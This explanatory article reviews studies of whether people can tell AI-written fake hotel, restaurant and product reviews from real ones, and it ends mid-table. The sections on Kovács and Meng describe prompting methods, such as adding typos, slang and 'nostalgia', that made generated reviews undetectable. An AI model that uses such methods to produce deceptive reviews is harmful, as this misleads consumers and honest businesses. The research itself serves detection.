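# How well people can tell AI-written deceptive reviews from human ones, and whether they mistake formal writing for machine writing

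## What AI-written deceptive reviews are and how detection is scored

An AI-written deceptive review is a text generated by a language model (software such as ChatGPT, which writes in response to instructions) and presented as a customer's account of a hotel stay, meal or purchase that never happened. Such reviews are cheap to make. In *MAiDE-up*, Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024) spent between 250 and 300 dollars on 10,000 of them in ten languages, or about three cents each. Researchers have tested whether people can tell them from real reviews, which are reviews taken from a platform and treated as the work of human customers. People's accuracy in these tests ranges from chance to nearly perfect, depending on who reads and what they read. A related question is whether readers tend to mistake formal or complicated writing for machine writing.

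### Three kinds of review

Studies of "fake" or "AI" reviews often mix three kinds of review: false reviews written by people, such as a hotel owner posing as a delighted guest; false reviews written by a language model; and honest reviews written by real customers and polished by a model. The first two kinds are untrue, and the last two contain machine-written prose. Whether a review is fake and whether AI wrote it are therefore different questions, and a reader could be good at answering one but very bad at answering the other.

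Review platforms have to deal with all three. Tripadvisor (2025) reported that it stopped 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, and 54% of that fraud was "review boosting", in which owners, employees or other people tied to a business praise it. The company separately listed the 214,000 AI-generated reviews it removed that year. Becky Foley, its head of trust and safety, said that removing them helps users avoid a "sea of sameness". Her complaint is about bland prose, so it applies to polished honest reviews as much as to invented ones.

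In American law, the test depends on the reviewer's experience instead. The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, put into effect in October 2024, covers reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or service, or what happened when they did. An FTC press release gives AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by someone who does not exist. The test does not depend on who or what wrote the text, so a guest who has ChatGPT fix the grammar in an accurate review of a real stay has not misrepresented anything.

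Some experiments count human reviews that AI has rephrased as AI-written. *ChatGPT or Human?* (2023) used the label "ChatGPT-generated" both for these and for reviews that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. The study's classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts, was less accurate on the rephrased reviews, so an accuracy figure depends partly on which sort of text the researchers chose. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) asked ChatGPT to rewrite 25 Yelp reviews in its own voice and treated the results as AI-written.

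The same researchers also tested whether readers care about the difference. They showed 587 people real Yelp reviews and varied only the stated authorship: written by the customer, written by the customer and edited by ChatGPT, or written by ChatGPT. Some participants were also told that the review came from a "verified in-person experience". Without that assurance, the label "written by ChatGPT" lowered authenticity ratings by 1.35 points on a seven-point scale, and "edited by ChatGPT" lowered them by 0.71. With it, the drops were only 0.30 and 0.26, and neither was significant at the 5% level. This suggests that readers are bothered mostly by the suspicion that nobody had the experience described. The main analysis somewhat overstates the effect of verification because it leaves out participants who were given the assurance but did not believe it, an exclusion the researchers had announced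 in advance.

### Why "inherently deceptive"

*I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of deceptive text. A person who invents a hotel stay deceives intentionally, whereas a model's account of a stay is "inherently deceptive" because the model has no contact with the material world and cannot have stayed anywhere. The title comes from a ChatGPT review that included the claim "I slept like a baby every night". A model could correctly describe a room as spacious and clean from its training data, but its claim to have slept there would still be false. *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) also compared ChatGPT's hotel reviews with human ones. Its published version has "inherently false" in the title, according to the Stanford Social Media Lab's list of papers from the *Journal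 of Language and Social Psychology*. "False" is arguably the better word, because deception usually requires intent.

The argument covers reviews that a model makes up, but not real guests' reviews that a model has only polished.

There is also evidence that AI-written reviews differ from human ones in other ways than invented reviews differ from truthful ones, so learning to spot machine text is not the same as learning to spot lies. Giorgi and colleagues took 400 truthful and 400 invented human reviews of Chicago hotels, added 400 by ChatGPT, and used software to estimate 13 traits of the apparent author of each, such as age, empathy and extraversion. Only empathy differed significantly between the truthful and the invented human reviews. ChatGPT's reviews differed more from both groups than the two groups did from each other, and varied less from one review to the next.

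### The older baseline: fakes by people

The human reviews in that comparison came from Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, whose data many later studies reuse. To be sure the reviews were fake, the researchers commissioned them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid 400 Americans a dollar each to write a glowing hotel review, imagining that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a fake one. The reviews covered 20 popular Chicago hotels, with 20 fakes for each.

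For the truthful half, the researchers started with all 6,977 Tripadvisor reviews of the same hotels. They kept only five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped anyone's first review, since first-time accounts are more likely to be fraudulent. From the remaining 2,124, they picked 400 with lengths similar to the fakes. These precautions make it more likely that the reviews were truthful, but can't guarantee it. The same uncertainty applies to every later study that takes its "real" reviews from a platform.

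Three student volunteers then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right, and only the best of the three did significantly better than guessing. They barely agreed with each other. All three leaned toward believing what they read, which psychologists call truth bias. The second judge called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. Telling judges the true proportion in advance reduced this bias, but overall performance stayed about the same.

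Three students are a small sample for a claim about people in general, but larger samples give a similar picture. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on deceptive hotel reviews and found that people without help were right 51.1% of the time. The University of York's *Human instinct can be as useful as algorithms in detecting online 'deception'* (2021) is more positive about a study in which 380 people each judged three hotel reviews, and describes their gut instinct as surprisingly effective. But it also warns against truth bias and its opposite, deception bias, the assumption that everything online is fake.

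Software did far better than the students on the Chicago reviews. Ott and colleagues' best classifier, which used single words, pairs of neighbouring words and counts of psychological word categories, was 89.8% accurate. It learned that words such as "bathroom", "floor" and "small" pointed to a truthful review, while "husband" and "vacation" pointed to a fake, perhaps because people who have never seen a room have trouble describing its layout. The researchers always tested it on hotels that were not in its training data. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier had studied hundreds of labelled examples and the students had not. Its score also covers all 800 reviews, while the students' scores cover 160.

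### Scoring a judge

A single accuracy figure can hide differences in the kinds of mistakes judges make. Suppose two judges each read 100 real and 100 AI-written reviews and label every one "human" or "AI". One tends to answer "human" when unsure, and the other tends to answer "AI".

| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews labelled "AI" (of 100) | 40 | 90 |
| Real reviews labelled "AI" (of 100) | 10 | 60 |
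| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Precision | 80% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all labels that are correct. The trusting judge gets 40 AI-written and 90 real reviews right, and the suspicious judge gets 90 and 40 right, so each labels 130 out of 200 correctly. The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of AI-written reviews that the judge catches. It is 40% for the trusting judge and 90% for the suspicious one. The *false alarm rate* is the share of real reviews that the judge wrongly calls AI, here 10% and 60% respectively. The two judges are equally accurate, but the trusting one mostly errs by missing AI-written reviews and the suspicious one by calling real reviews AI.

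*Precision* asks how far to trust the label "AI" once a judge has given it. The trusting judge used it 50 times and was right 40 times, hence 80%. *F1* combines precision and detection rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 can mislead. When half the reviews are AI-written, someone who labels every review "AI" without reading it has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. That is higher than the trusting judge's F1, even though the trusting judge has some ability to tell the reviews apart. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common AI-written reviews are. Experiments usually make them half of the total. The 214,000 that Tripadvisor removed were about 0.7% of the 31.1 million reviews it received that year, though it surely missed some. If 10 reviews in 1,000 were AI-written, the trusting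 judge would catch 4 and falsely accuse 99 customers, and precision would fall from 80% to about 4%.

To separate ability from leaning, psychologists use signal detection theory. The idea is that each review leaves the judge with an impression of how machine-like it is. The impressions from real reviews form one bell curve and those from AI-written reviews form another, further along the scale. The judge picks a cut-off point and calls everything beyond it "AI". Two numbers then describe the judge:

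d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. At zero the judge cannot tell the texts apart at all. At 1, a judge with no leaning would be right about 69% of the time, and at 2 about 84%. *Response bias*, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the judge leans toward "human", and a negative c means a leaning toward "AI". (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite, so researchers adjust perfect scores slightly before using the formulas.)

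For the trusting judge, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77. For the suspicious judge, the z values are 1.28 and 0.25, so d′ is again 1.03 but c is −0.77. The two judges are equally good at telling the texts apart but put the cut-off in different places. If either had put it in the middle, their accuracy would have been about 70%.

The same calculations, with "fake" in place of "AI", show that the first two Chicago students differed mainly in how readily they called a review fake. The first judge caught 36.3% of the fakes with a false alarm rate of 12.5%, and the second caught 18.8% with a false alarm rate of 5%. Their accuracies are five points apart, but their d′ values are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.76. Their c values are 0.75 and 1.27, which means the second judge was much more reluctant to call a review fake. The third judge, with a d′ of 0.17,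 could hardly tell fake reviews from real ones. These values are rough because each judge saw only 80 reviews of each kind, but the classifier's d′ of about 2.5 is too far above them for the gap to be due to chance.

Response bias matters especially when testing whether readers mistake formal writing for machine writing. If they do, their cut-off for calling a review AI-written may look neutral on average, even though they misjudge formal human reviews as AI-written and casual AI reviews as human. Detecting this pattern requires classifying the reviews by style and comparing the errors for each style.

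### Formal is not the same as complex

*Formality* is the use of impersonal, careful, standard language in place of casual or conversational language. *Complexity* is how dense and hard to read a text is, and researchers can measure it by such things as the length of sentences and words. People run the two together easily. Here is an invented review that is formal but simple:

> The room was clean. The staff were courteous. Guests may take breakfast from seven. I would recommend this hotel.

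And here is one that is casual but complex:

> ok so the bed my sister swore was the comfiest she'd slept on since that dump in Lisbon we'd booked by accident turned out kinda lumpy, though after we'd dragged our bags up four flights because the lift had died I'd have happily slept on a plank lol

The first text is simple enough for a child to read, with no sentence longer than six words, but it has no slang or contractions and is formal enough for a brochure. The second is informal, but it is a single 48-word sentence with nested clauses. Most of its words are short, so a measure based on word length would rate it as easier to read than a measure based on sentence length would.

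A reader who attributes the first review to a machine and the second to a person is reacting to formality, while one who does the reverse is reacting to complexity. Researchers cannot distinguish these readers in an experiment where the AI-written reviews are both more formal and more complex than the real ones, however accurate the readers are.

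## Ten native speakers and 200 hotel reviews

The claim that readers mistake complex and formal reviews for machine writing comes from one sentence in the *MAiDE-up* paper. Ignat and colleagues generated 10,000 reviews with AI and asked ten native speakers to tell some of them from real ones. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the study in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, changing "GPT-generated" in the title to "AI-generated". They still showed the human results on their conference poster, where they invited visitors to try the task as a game.

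### Building the two sets of reviews

For the human half, the researchers collected 10,000 reviews from Booking.com, 1,000 in each of ten languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Korean, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The hotels were in ten capital cities, mostly of countries where people speak those languages. New Delhi replaced Moscow because reviews of Moscow hotels were restricted. Half of the reviews in each language were positive, with a score of 7 to 10, and half had a score of 6 or less. Booking.com accepts reviews only from people who stayed at the hotel or at least visited it, and uses staff and software to weed out fakes.

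Booking.com asks guests for two short texts, an "upside" and a "downside", either of which can be left blank. One guest who gave a hotel 10 out of 10 praised the shower and the bed under "upside" and complained about the menu under "downside". This format encourages lists of good and bad points more than stories, so it offers few opportunities for invented experiences such as ChatGPT's claims of sleeping like a baby. It also gives readers little text to judge, since the real reviews averaged about 41 words and the generated ones about 47.

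GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote the other half. Ignat and colleagues began each request with a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets how the model behaves. They told GPT-4 that it was a well-travelled native tourist (native French, native Korean and so on) who reviewed hotels after staying in them. Each review had to include an upside, a downside and a score from 1 to 10. The prompt ended with an instruction to write reviews "always in consistent styles, tone, sentence structure". This probably made the reviews easier to spot, because thousands of hotel guests don't all write in the same style.

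After the system prompt, the researchers added two staged exchanges in which a "user" asked for a review and an "assistant" supplied a real one, drawn at random from their Booking.com collection. GPT-4 therefore saw two guests' reviews as if it had written them, a technique known as few-shot prompting. The researchers turned to this because, when they only described the two-part format, GPT-4 tended to leave the downside of a positive review blank, and the upside of a negative one. Real guests often fill in both. The examples solved this problem, and they probably also pulled GPT-4's style toward that of the guests, which would make its reviews harder for people to detect than ones written from a simple request.

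The final request came from a pool of 36 written by native speakers. Each writer produced a positive and a negative request in their own language and another pair in English. Ten writers would have made 40, but the preprint lists requests from only nine languages, leaving out English. The requests differ a good deal, though no writer asked for casual language. The Chinese writer asked GPT-4 to mimic a human, the Romanian writer wanted it to write like a Romanian who had visited the hotel, and the Italian writer asked for at least three aspects of the stay. One of the Korean requests is written as if by a guest who enjoyed a hotel last week and wants someone else to write the review.

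To check quality, native speakers then read about 100 of the generated reviews in their own languages. They found nonsensical phrases in some of the Chinese reviews and noticed a formal tone in the Romanian, Korean and Spanish ones.

### How well the annotators did

Ten native speakers labelled 200 randomly chosen reviews, 100 real and 100 AI-written, as deceptive or not. They were right 71.5% of the time. Ignat and colleagues conclude that people find the task "moderately difficult". A caption elsewhere in the preprint describes it as "very challenging for humans", which seems overstated, since guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

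The preprint reports no margin of error. With 200 reviews, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 65% to 78%. The true uncertainty is larger because that range accounts only for the choice of reviews, and ten other annotators might have done better or worse. The preprint also leaves out how the researchers recruited and instructed the annotators.

It is also unclear whether the annotators were the same native speakers who had written the requests and checked the quality of the output. If they were, the test did not measure how well ordinary readers do, because the annotators had just read 100 GPT-4 reviews in their own language and so had a lot of practice.

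Accuracy by language runs from 65% to 80%:

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Romanian | 80% |
| Chinese, Korean, Russian | 75% |
| French, German, Italian, Spanish | 70% |
| English, Turkish | 65% |

All of these figures are multiples of five and their average is exactly 71.5%, probably because each language had 20 reviews and one annotator, although Ignat and colleagues do not state this. If so, the best score was 16 out of 20 and the worst was 13. Twenty reviews are far too few to rank the languages. The 95% range would be about 58% to 92% for Romanian and 43% to 82% for English. Taken alone, none of the six scores of 65% or 70% would be significantly better than guessing.

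The ten scores are, if anything, suspiciously close together. With 20 reviews each, ten equally skilled annotators would typically end up about six reviews apart from best to worst by luck alone, but these were only three apart. So there is no evidence here that GPT-4's reviews are easier to spot in one language than in another. Even a large gap would be hard to interpret with one annotator per language, since the Romanian speaker might be a sharper reader than the English speaker.

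### Which way they erred

Ignat and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of the annotators' mistakes, but they do report an F1 of 0.691, and this makes a partial reconstruction possible. The annotators made 57 mistakes in all. Call the correct answers in the class that F1 scores "hits". Then the formula for F1 comes to the same thing as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + 57)

With 64 hits this is 0.692, and with 63 it is 0.689, so 64 is the closest fit. The trouble is that the preprint does not identify the class. It must be one class and not an average of the two, because an untrained classifier in the same study has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of zero. That combination arises when a classifier gives every review the same label and F1 scores the other label. But the 64 hits could be AI-written reviews or real ones, which leaves two possible sets of results:

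| | If F1 scores "generated" | If F1 scores "real" |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews caught (of 100) | 64 | 79 |
| Real reviews wrongly called AI-written (of 100) | 21 | 36 |
| Precision of the label "AI-written" | 75% | 69% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.22 | −0.22 |

The annotators tended to trust the reviews in the first case and to suspect them in the second. Researchers usually score the class they are trying to detect, which favours the first case, but this is only a convention, and the published figures fit both cases equally well.

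The leaning is slight in any case. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, 57 of them would split at least as unevenly as 36 to 21 by chance about 6% of the time. Under both reconstructions, the annotators separated the two kinds of review moderately well but mistook at least 21 of the 100 real guests' reviews for AI-written ones.

### Annotators against software

The researchers also trained classifiers on the same task. The strongest was XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text in 100 languages, which they trained further on labelled reviews. They also used a Random Forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and gave it word counts and style scores as input. They trained two versions of each classifier, one on 16,000 labelled reviews and the other on 200, or ten of each kind per language.

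The d′ values below are again reconstructions from accuracy and F1. They come out the same whichever class F1 scores.

| Judge | Labelled reviews in training | Accuracy | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten annotators | not stated | 71.5% | 0.691 | 1.16 |
| Random Forest | 200 | 70.6% | 0.668 | 1.15 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 200 | 76.6% | 0.801 | 1.80 |
| Random Forest | 16,000 | 89.3% | 0.892 | 2.49 |
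| XLM-RoBERTa | 16,000 | 94.8% | 0.949 | 3.31 |

With plenty of training data, both classifiers are far better than the annotators. Ignat and colleagues describe people as comparable to the classifiers trained on 200 examples. That's fair on accuracy, since the classifiers' scores of 70.6% and 76.6% both fall within the annotators' margin of error. On d′, the annotators are level with the Random Forest, but XLM-RoBERTa is clearly better than they are at separating the two kinds of review. Its accuracy doesn't fully reflect this ability because its cut-off is badly placed. It correctly classified 94% of the reviews of one kind and only 59% of the other. With the cut-off in the middle, it would have been about 82% accurate.

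All the software's training reviews came from the same model, prompts and platform as the reviews in the test, an advantage that no reader of a review site has. It didn't need many of them, since its accuracy levelled off at about 2,000 reviews.

With 200 examples, XLM-RoBERTa did worst on Korean and English reviews and best on German and Romanian ones. Ignat and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4 writes more convincing reviews in Korean and English, and they point to a moderate correlation (0.53) with the amount of training text available in each language. With only ten languages, that correlation could easily be due to chance. The annotators also did well on Romanian and poorly on English, but Korean was one of their better languages. Their scores are too noisy for this comparison with the model to mean much.

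The classifier did slightly worse on positive reviews (79.9%) than on negative ones (82.6%). It also did worse on reviews from Turkish and Korean requests than on those from English and French requests. There are no matching figures for the annotators, so it is unknown whether people also found these reviews harder to judge.

### The remark about complex and formal reviews

The only direct evidence on formality is one sentence, in which Ignat and colleagues write that the annotators found the task challenging and that "they tend to label more complex and formal reviews as AI-generated". It is unclear whether the annotators reported this about themselves or the researchers noticed it in the labels. The difference matters because people are often wrong about what drives their own choices. Ignat and colleagues give no count of the formal reviews that annotators labelled as AI-written, no correlation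 with any measure of formality, and no breakdown of the mistakes by style.

The quality check lends some support to this, since native speakers had noticed a formal tone in the generated Romanian, Korean and Spanish reviews. The formality may have been obvious to them. In Korean, for example, the most frequent word in the generated reviews was a bookish word for "very" (*maeu*), while real guests preferred a more casual one (*neomu*). But if GPT-4 was more formal than the guests, formality was a good clue, and annotators who treated it as a sign of AI would have scored higher. Annotators did score slightly higher in those three languages (45 of 60 reviews right, or 75%) than in the other seven (98 of 140, or 70%), but a gap that small is well within chance.

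The two remarks may not be independent either. If the same people checked the reviews for quality and later took the test, they already believed that GPT-4 writes formally when they took it, and the paper reports the same impression twice.

The sentence also conflates formality with complexity, as does the paper's analysis. Ignat and colleagues found that the generated English reviews scored higher than real ones on an index of complexity, and wrote that this matched what they had seen in the quality check. But in that check they had seen a formal tone rather than complexity, and in three languages other than English.

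The classifiers' results give some reason to doubt that complexity was what helped the annotators. The Random Forest did little better than chance with either readability scores or the complexity index alone. With readability scores, which depend on the length of words and sentences, it was 57.3% accurate even after training on 16,000 reviews. With the complexity index, which is based on counts of grammatical words such as articles and pronouns, it was 53.9% accurate.

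This is an imperfect test of complexity as a clue. The researchers had readability scores for only seven of the languages and the complexity index for only four, and they filled the gaps with averages. The classifier also handled all ten languages together, although a normal readability score in Italian is very different from one in English. Still, the annotators did much better than either score alone, so they were probably relying on something else.

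Careful spelling is one candidate. The researchers list the 20 words that most helped the Random Forest recognise each kind of review. The list for real reviews includes the Turkish "cok" and the Spanish "habitacion" and "ubicacion", which all lack the marks that correct spelling requires (*çok*, *habitación*, *ubicación*). Guests typing in a hurry leave such marks out, but the words on the list for generated reviews mostly have them. Correct spelling is a matter of formality, not complexity, so a reader who took careful writing as a sign of GPT-4 would have had some justification in these languages.

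The same rule can also mislead. In the sample reviews that Ignat and colleagues print in English, a real guest wrote that the receptionists were "usually eager to help with any queries", and one of GPT-4's reviews begins "Nothing. Horrible experience." Anyone who assumed that formal writing came from a machine and blunt writing from a person would misjudge both. The rule does work on another of GPT-4's lines, "The breakfast offerings could be more varied".

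Comparing the formal and casual human reviews that people mistook for AI writing would show how often treating formality as a sign of AI misleads them. But with only 21 or 36 such mistakes across ten languages, the comparison might miss a modest effect.

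## Controlled experiments with ordinary consumers

Unlike most consumers, the *MAiDE-up* annotators may have had practice with GPT-4's reviews before they took the test. Several teams have recruited ordinary people online and paid them to spend a few minutes judging reviews. In tests using reviews from GPT-3 and later models, these participants were right about 45% to 57% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the annotators.

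### From clumsy generators to GPT-3

Text from early generators was easier to detect. Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019), in *Judge the Judges*, tested 12 generators, all from before 2018. They trained 11 on Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. As a check, they added a Google model that had never trained on reviews. They mixed 150 reviews from each generator with 1,800 real ones. Each of 900 Mechanical Turk workers labelled 20 reviews, half of them machine-written, so every review received five judgments.

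The workers were right 66.6% of the time. They recognised 79% of the real reviews but only 54% of the machine-written ones. Taking the majority of the five verdicts on each review raised accuracy to 72.6%, mostly because accuracy on real reviews rose to 88%. The majority still caught only 57% of the machine-written reviews. Some of these evidently fooled most of the people who read them, so more readers wouldn't have helped much.

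Reviews from the generators with the least varied output fooled people most often, although they were the easiest for software to detect. This makes sense because each worker saw only ten machine-written reviews, too few to notice that a generator repeats itself. A classifier that has processed thousands can detect the repetition.

Some workers also explained their choices, mostly citing clumsy writing such as bad grammar, odd wording, repetition and self-contradiction. But Gârbacea and colleagues note that workers were also likely to call a review fake if it was "too formal", lacked emotion and personal pronouns, or was vague. Readers were therefore already linking formality with machines five years before the *MAiDE-up* preprint, even though machine-written text was then better known for garbled sentences. The remark covers formality but not complexity and, like the later one in *MAiDE-up*,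 doesn't include a count of how often formality misled readers.

Salminen and colleagues (2022) studied product reviews written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that study struggled to identify these reviews, while a model trained for the task did well.

Gambetti and Han (2023), in *Combat AI With AI*, used GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT developed. They started with reviews of New York restaurants by "elite" Yelp users, whom Yelp vets and who tend to write carefully. They gave GPT-3 a restaurant's name and the text of an elite review, and prompted it to write a review based on them. The generated reviews therefore drew on real customers' observations, like the polished reviews in some other studies. The prompt didn't ask for a casual style, and GPT-3 didn't always produce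 one. One real review began "So happy there's a dim sum spot near my hood!", and GPT-3's version was "Jin Fong is the place to go!"

Gambetti and Han found their participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Participants first saw 15 example pairs of reviews, and then tried to pick the AI-written review in each of 38 further pairs. Each pair had one human and one AI-written review, matched for length. After the researchers excluded ten inattentive people, the remaining 80 were right 57.1% of the time.

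Gambetti and Han conclude that people generally can't tell AI-written reviews from human ones, but their participants seem to have done slightly better than chance. The 80 participants' scores had a standard deviation of 13.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average score is about 54% to 60%, which is above what guessing would produce. Participants said they couldn't decide 11% of the time. It is unclear whether these answers counted as wrong, but if they did, participants were right about 64% of the time when they made a choice.

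Accuracy was about 62% when both reviews in a pair described the same restaurant, and between 51% and 55% when they described different restaurants. Perhaps readers notice what one review leaves out more easily when they can compare it with another of the same place. But there were only about ten pairs of each type, so a few easy pairs could have produced the gap.

### GPT-4 on restaurants

The best-known experiments are by Balázs Kovács, a professor of organisational behaviour at Yale. In *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) tested 301 people in two studies. According to Tech Newsday (2024), they were native English speakers from the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland and Australia, with an average age of 47.

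For Study 1, Kovács took 100 Yelp reviews from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. He gave GPT-4 real reviews and asked it to write similar ones of the same restaurants, with about the same length and style. Each of 151 participants judged whether a human or AI wrote each of 20 reviews from the combined set of 200. They were right about half the time.

Kovács offered a bonus to anyone who got at least 16 of the 20 right. Only six participants earned it, according to *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can* (2024), a Yale article that the Association of American Universities (AAU) republished. That is still more than guessing would usually produce. Someone guessing at random has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so a group of 151 guessers would usually have one winner or none. Six would happen in about one of every 3,000 such groups. A few participants probably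 had some skill. If so, others must have done worse than chance, since the average was about 50%.

Kovács had first run a pilot with a simpler prompt. GPT-4 wrote longer texts than he wanted, and participants often recognised the human reviews by their typos, misspellings and words in capitals. He therefore rewrote the prompt so that GPT-4 kept its reviews short and included such quirks. The main study tested how well people could tell the reviews apart when these quirks no longer distinguished them. That makes it a fair test of how well people detect carefully disguised reviews, but a poor guide to how well they would spot a review that someone simply asked GPT-4 to write and then posted.

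GPT-4 could draw on a real customer's experience in Study 1, but Study 2 came closer to having it invent one. Kovács randomly picked ten real reviews for each of 100 restaurants and had GPT-4 make up new reviews of the same restaurants without reusing any of the language. The remaining 150 participants rated reviews on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars* reports that they judged 64% of the AI-written reviews to be human, compared with 53% of the human ones. The AAU article reports that they were also more confident when they mistook an AI-written review for a human one.

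Kovács calls this "AI hyperrealism", meaning that the imitation seems more real than the real thing. It's a different result from being unable to tell. If participants had seen no difference at all, they would have called both kinds of review human equally often. Instead they noticed something and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Treating every answer other than "human" as "AI", they were right about 45% of the time, and they would have reached 55% by reversing all their answers. (The scale had a middle option, so these figures are approximate.)

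If Kovács kept the instruction to include typos and capitals, they may be part of the explanation. Readers who take such slips as signs of a human writer would then have trusted GPT-4's deliberate ones and suspected real customers who spell properly. The published summaries don't show whether this happened.

The results varied little with the reviews' length, rating or emotional tone, or with participants' sex, education or AI expertise. Younger participants did somewhat better. Kovács also ran the reviews through AI detectors, which too misclassified GPT-4's reviews as human-written.

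### Fifty Amazon reviews

Meng and colleagues went further than Kovács in disguising the AI-written reviews. They first studied thousands of real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. These were typically short and conversational, averaging 30 words, and misspellings were common. The researchers used these observations to write long instructions for o1, a ChatGPT model from 2024. They asked for a casual and relaxed tone, slang in moderation, some very short sentences, no semicolons and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They also asked for touches of "episodic memory or nostalgia" to suggest that the reviewer had used the product.

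They then showed each participant the same 50 reviews, 25 written by o1 and 25 real. They recruited participants in Britain through Prolific to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. After they removed 12 people with missing data, 288 remained, with an average age of 47. All were fluent in English, though not necessarily native speakers. The researchers told participants to imagine that they worked in Amazon's quality assurance department and had to flag suspicious reviews. Participants saw each review beside its product information, answered "real" or "fake", and rated their confidence. They received an hourly rate, and the paper mentions no bonus for correct answers. The researchers expected the task to take about ten minutes, or 12 seconds per review.

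Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They caught 35.8% of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flagged 34.2% of the real ones, so they were almost exactly as suspicious of people as they were of o1. The sensitivity and response bias follow from these two rates:

d′ = z(35.8%) − z(34.2%) = −0.36 − (−0.41) ≈ 0.04

c = −0.5 × (−0.36 − 0.41) ≈ 0.39

A d′ of 0.04 is effectively zero. The positive c means that participants leaned toward answering "real". People who answer "real" about two-thirds of the time, whatever they are reading, will get about two-thirds of the real reviews right and one-third of the fakes, without any skill at recognising real reviews. This bias explains why participants were right about 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fake ones. The researchers overinterpret this difference when they describe participants as "moderately better" at recognising real reviews.

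Average confidence was 67, well above the accuracy of 51%, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence. The comparison works only if participants understood the number as their chance of being right, and someone could just as easily have used 67 to mean "fairly sure". A better reason to distrust their confidence is that it had no significant correlation with accuracy.

Accuracy rose only slightly with practice over the session (a correlation of 0.31 between a review's position and the share of people who got it right) and levelled off at around 51.5% after about 35 reviews. Confidence fell by about three points over the same period. Participants also sped up, so some may just have been getting bored.

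Younger people did better, as in Kovács's studies, but the correlation with age was only −0.14, so age accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. Familiarity with language models, which participants rated from "never used" to "use professionally", made no significant difference, and neither did education.

However, participants differed little in skill, so there was little for these traits to explain. If everyone had guessed on all 50 questions, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about seven percentage points, and the actual figure was about eight. Most of the variation in scores was therefore chance, which makes this a weak test of whether experience with AI helps. People who use language models every day might do better on reviews that are possible to spot.

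### Negative reviews

*Genuine or Fake?* (Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow, 2025), a paper for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, tested 151 consumers on six reviews each. Of their 906 judgements, 53.2% were correct. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 56%, so the consumers may have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to tell the reviews apart.

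Consumers were especially bad at detecting negative AI-written reviews, and Meng and colleagues also found that people were more likely to miss these. This may be because people expect fake reviews to be advertisements. That used to be a sensible assumption, and Tripadvisor's figures on review boosting suggest it still is for a lot of fraud.

Some evidence suggests that AI is changing this. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), Lerman, Rigbi and Dover analysed 13.8 million reviews of businesses posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024, comparing the week before and the week after OpenAI released models or cut prices. Their comparison group was the reviews Trustpilot marks as verified because it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. After new models came out, the unverified reviews became more negative relative to the verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star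 ratings. Price cuts alone had little effect.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that some firms are using AI to attack their competitors. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't identify individual AI-written reviews or their authors. Trustpilot's filters might also have been better at removing fake praise than fake complaints. If Lerman and colleagues are right, the kind of review that people are worst at spotting has become more common.

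### Whether people really "cannot tell"

Kovács writes that people "cannot recognize AI-written reviews", and Meng and colleagues use "indistinguishable" in their title. The table below compares these results with the others. The d′ and c values were calculated from the published rates. For Gambetti and Han, d′ is corrected because choosing between two reviews is easier than judging one alone.

| Experiment | Readers | Accuracy | AI-written reviews caught | Real reviews called AI-written | d′ | c |
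|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gârbacea and colleagues | 900 | 66.6% | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Gambetti and Han | 80 | 57.1% | pairs | pairs | 0.25 | – |
| Kovács, Study 1 | 151 | about 50% | – | – | about 0 | – |
| Kovács, Study 2 | 150 | about 45% | 36% | 47% | −0.28 | 0.22 |
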